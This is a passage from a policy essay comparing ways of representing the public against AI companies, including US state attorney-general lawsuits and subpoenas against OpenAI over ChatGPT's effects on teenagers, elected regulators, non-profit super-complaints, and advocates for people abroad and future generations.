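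OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is little help in understanding the few who use it for hours while in distress. OpenAI's argument that policies should apply to the whole industry is better. A court order against one company doesn't bind its competitors, so children may switch to another chatbot.

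*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, predicts that OpenAI will argue that ChatGPT's answers are speech protected by the US Constitution and that the people harmed were already in crisis. The states partly avoid these defences because they are suing mainly under consumer protection law. They can win by proving that OpenAI misled the public about its product, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

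### What public powers add

An American state attorney general doesn't have to prove that anybody supports the lawsuit, and so avoids most of the argument about admissibility that delays Dutch organisations.

Public enforcers can also demand documents before they sue. In June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It covers records on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and how the company keeps users engaged (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). By contrast, a person who requests data under the GDPR gets only their own personal data. OpenAI said it was cooperating with the states (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

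So far the lawsuits seem to depend more on private people than on these powers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) describes their shared evidence as limited and gives chat logs and whistleblower accounts as examples. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's complaint cites lawsuits by parents who blame ChatGPT for their children's deaths. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, had already filed a dozen cases for individuals, and it filed four more on the day the eight states sued. The states would have had a weaker case without people who knew they had been harmed and had help to sue.

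The states want remedies that go further than anything a European organisation has obtained. They ask for civil penalties, changes to ChatGPT and, in some of the suits, limits on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). I doubt that judges will grant the limits on this basis, because if a company misled parents about a chatbot, the natural remedy is to correct the statements and the product, and a ban on a line of research goes well beyond that.

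The cases against Meta show that lawsuits by state attorneys general can succeed. Attorneys general sued the company in 2023 over harm to children and settled in August 2026 for up to $18 billion and stronger safety measures. In New Mexico's separate case, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties and a judge added $567 million. These sums are much larger than those won in European representative actions, but the settlement took nearly three years, a delay similar to those in Europe.

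### What elections do to priorities

Voters elect the attorney general in most states. Seven of the eight who sued in October were Republicans, though Democrats in New York and California have pursued OpenAI too. In six of the eight states, the office was on the ballot 20 days after the lawsuits. That timing helps explain why the announcements concentrated on children, suicide and mass shootings, but it doesn't make the allegations weaker.

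Elections can make officials more loyal to the public. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, found that US states with elected utility regulators have more pro-consumer policies. They argue that utilities get little attention when voters choose a governor, because voters weigh many issues at once, whereas a separate election for regulators makes voters think about utilities. An attorney general deals with crime, fraud, opioids and much else, so by the same reasoning an AI case will affect the election for that office only if it is striking enough.

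*How Politics Influences the Energy Pricing Decisions of Elected Public Utilities Commissioners* found, from data and interviews, that elected commissioners favour consumers when inflation rises and when citizens complain more. This helps people who notice a problem, but a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her won't complain. Elected officials are even less likely to help a rejected group that is also unpopular, such as recent immigrants who can't vote.

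### Combining them with non-profit representatives

| | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit representative | Public sources, insiders, court orders | Depends on its funders | Often years | Donors, members, courts |
| State consumer advocate | Everything the company files | Own budget, but politicians choose its head | Follows the regulator's timetable | Governor or legislature |
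| Super-complaint | The regulator can collect it | As for other non-profits | An answer in about 90 days | The government or regulator that decides who qualifies |
| Paid participation | The file of the proceeding | The regulator decides on payment | Payment comes after the decision | The regulator |
| Attorney general | Subpoenas | Needs votes and campaign money | About three years against Meta | Voters |

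Nobody on this list is directly accountable to the people affected, unless those people are voters or members, and regulators rarely ask about this accountability. Seifter (2019) argues in *Second-Order Participation in Administrative Law* that American administrative law relies on interest groups for public participation but almost entirely overlooks how this reliance affects the value of that participation. A regulator that pays groups or gives them a right to an answer could at least ask how they consult the people they speak for.

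A public advocate would be the best partner for an organisation that suspects a breach but can't prove it. The organisation could pass on a former employee's complaint, and the advocate could check it against the company's file. Even if confidentiality prevented the advocate from sharing the documents, the advocate could itself raise the point with the regulator.

A lone advocate would be a single target for lobbying, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rivals to be able to replace a captured group. Non-profits with a right to super-complain would provide some of that rivalry. If the advocate ignored a problem, these non-profits could still force the regulator to give reasons for not acting on it.

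Paid participation would help most with cases that produce no damages, while attorneys general or their equivalents would help most with cases that need a subpoena. Most European countries have no elected official with a similar role, but consumer authorities and public prosecutors have some of the same powers. An organisation in Europe can give them its evidence, as Tech Justice Law's clients in effect did with the American states, but it then loses control of the case.

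The Dutch non-profit that suspects a developer of skipping its safety tests would benefit more from a right to an answer from the AI Office than from money. It already has engineers, but the Office can ignore it.

### People abroad and people not yet born

None of these arrangements requires anyone to act for people abroad or future people. An electricity advocate represents a state's present customers. If it pushes companies' returns so low that they stop investing, customers in twenty years may have worse power lines, and nobody at the hearing represents them. California pays groups that represent customers, which excludes people abroad and people not yet born. The Online Safety Act's procedure covers risks that haven't yet caused harm, but it protects only people in the UK.

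When attorneys general sue, they can incidentally help people they don't represent. If a court restricted self-improving models, the benefit would reach people in every country and perhaps later generations. If a court ordered OpenAI to protect teenagers in Iowa better, the company could change ChatGPT everywhere or only in Iowa, and a teenager in Kenya would have no say in that choice.

A legislature can appoint someone to speak for future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who reviews public bodies and makes recommendations that they must follow or give good reasons for rejecting. The commissioner can't sue an AI company, but an AI advocate with the same mandate and access to companies' files could at least ask about dangers that today's customers would accept for a cheaper product.

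People abroad can speak for themselves, so they need a right to be heard more than they need a guardian. Article 85 of the AI Act doesn't require complainants to live in the EU. A Kenyan consumer association could therefore report a chatbot that is also sold in Europe and breaks the Act there. The association would have no more right to an answer than a European association would.
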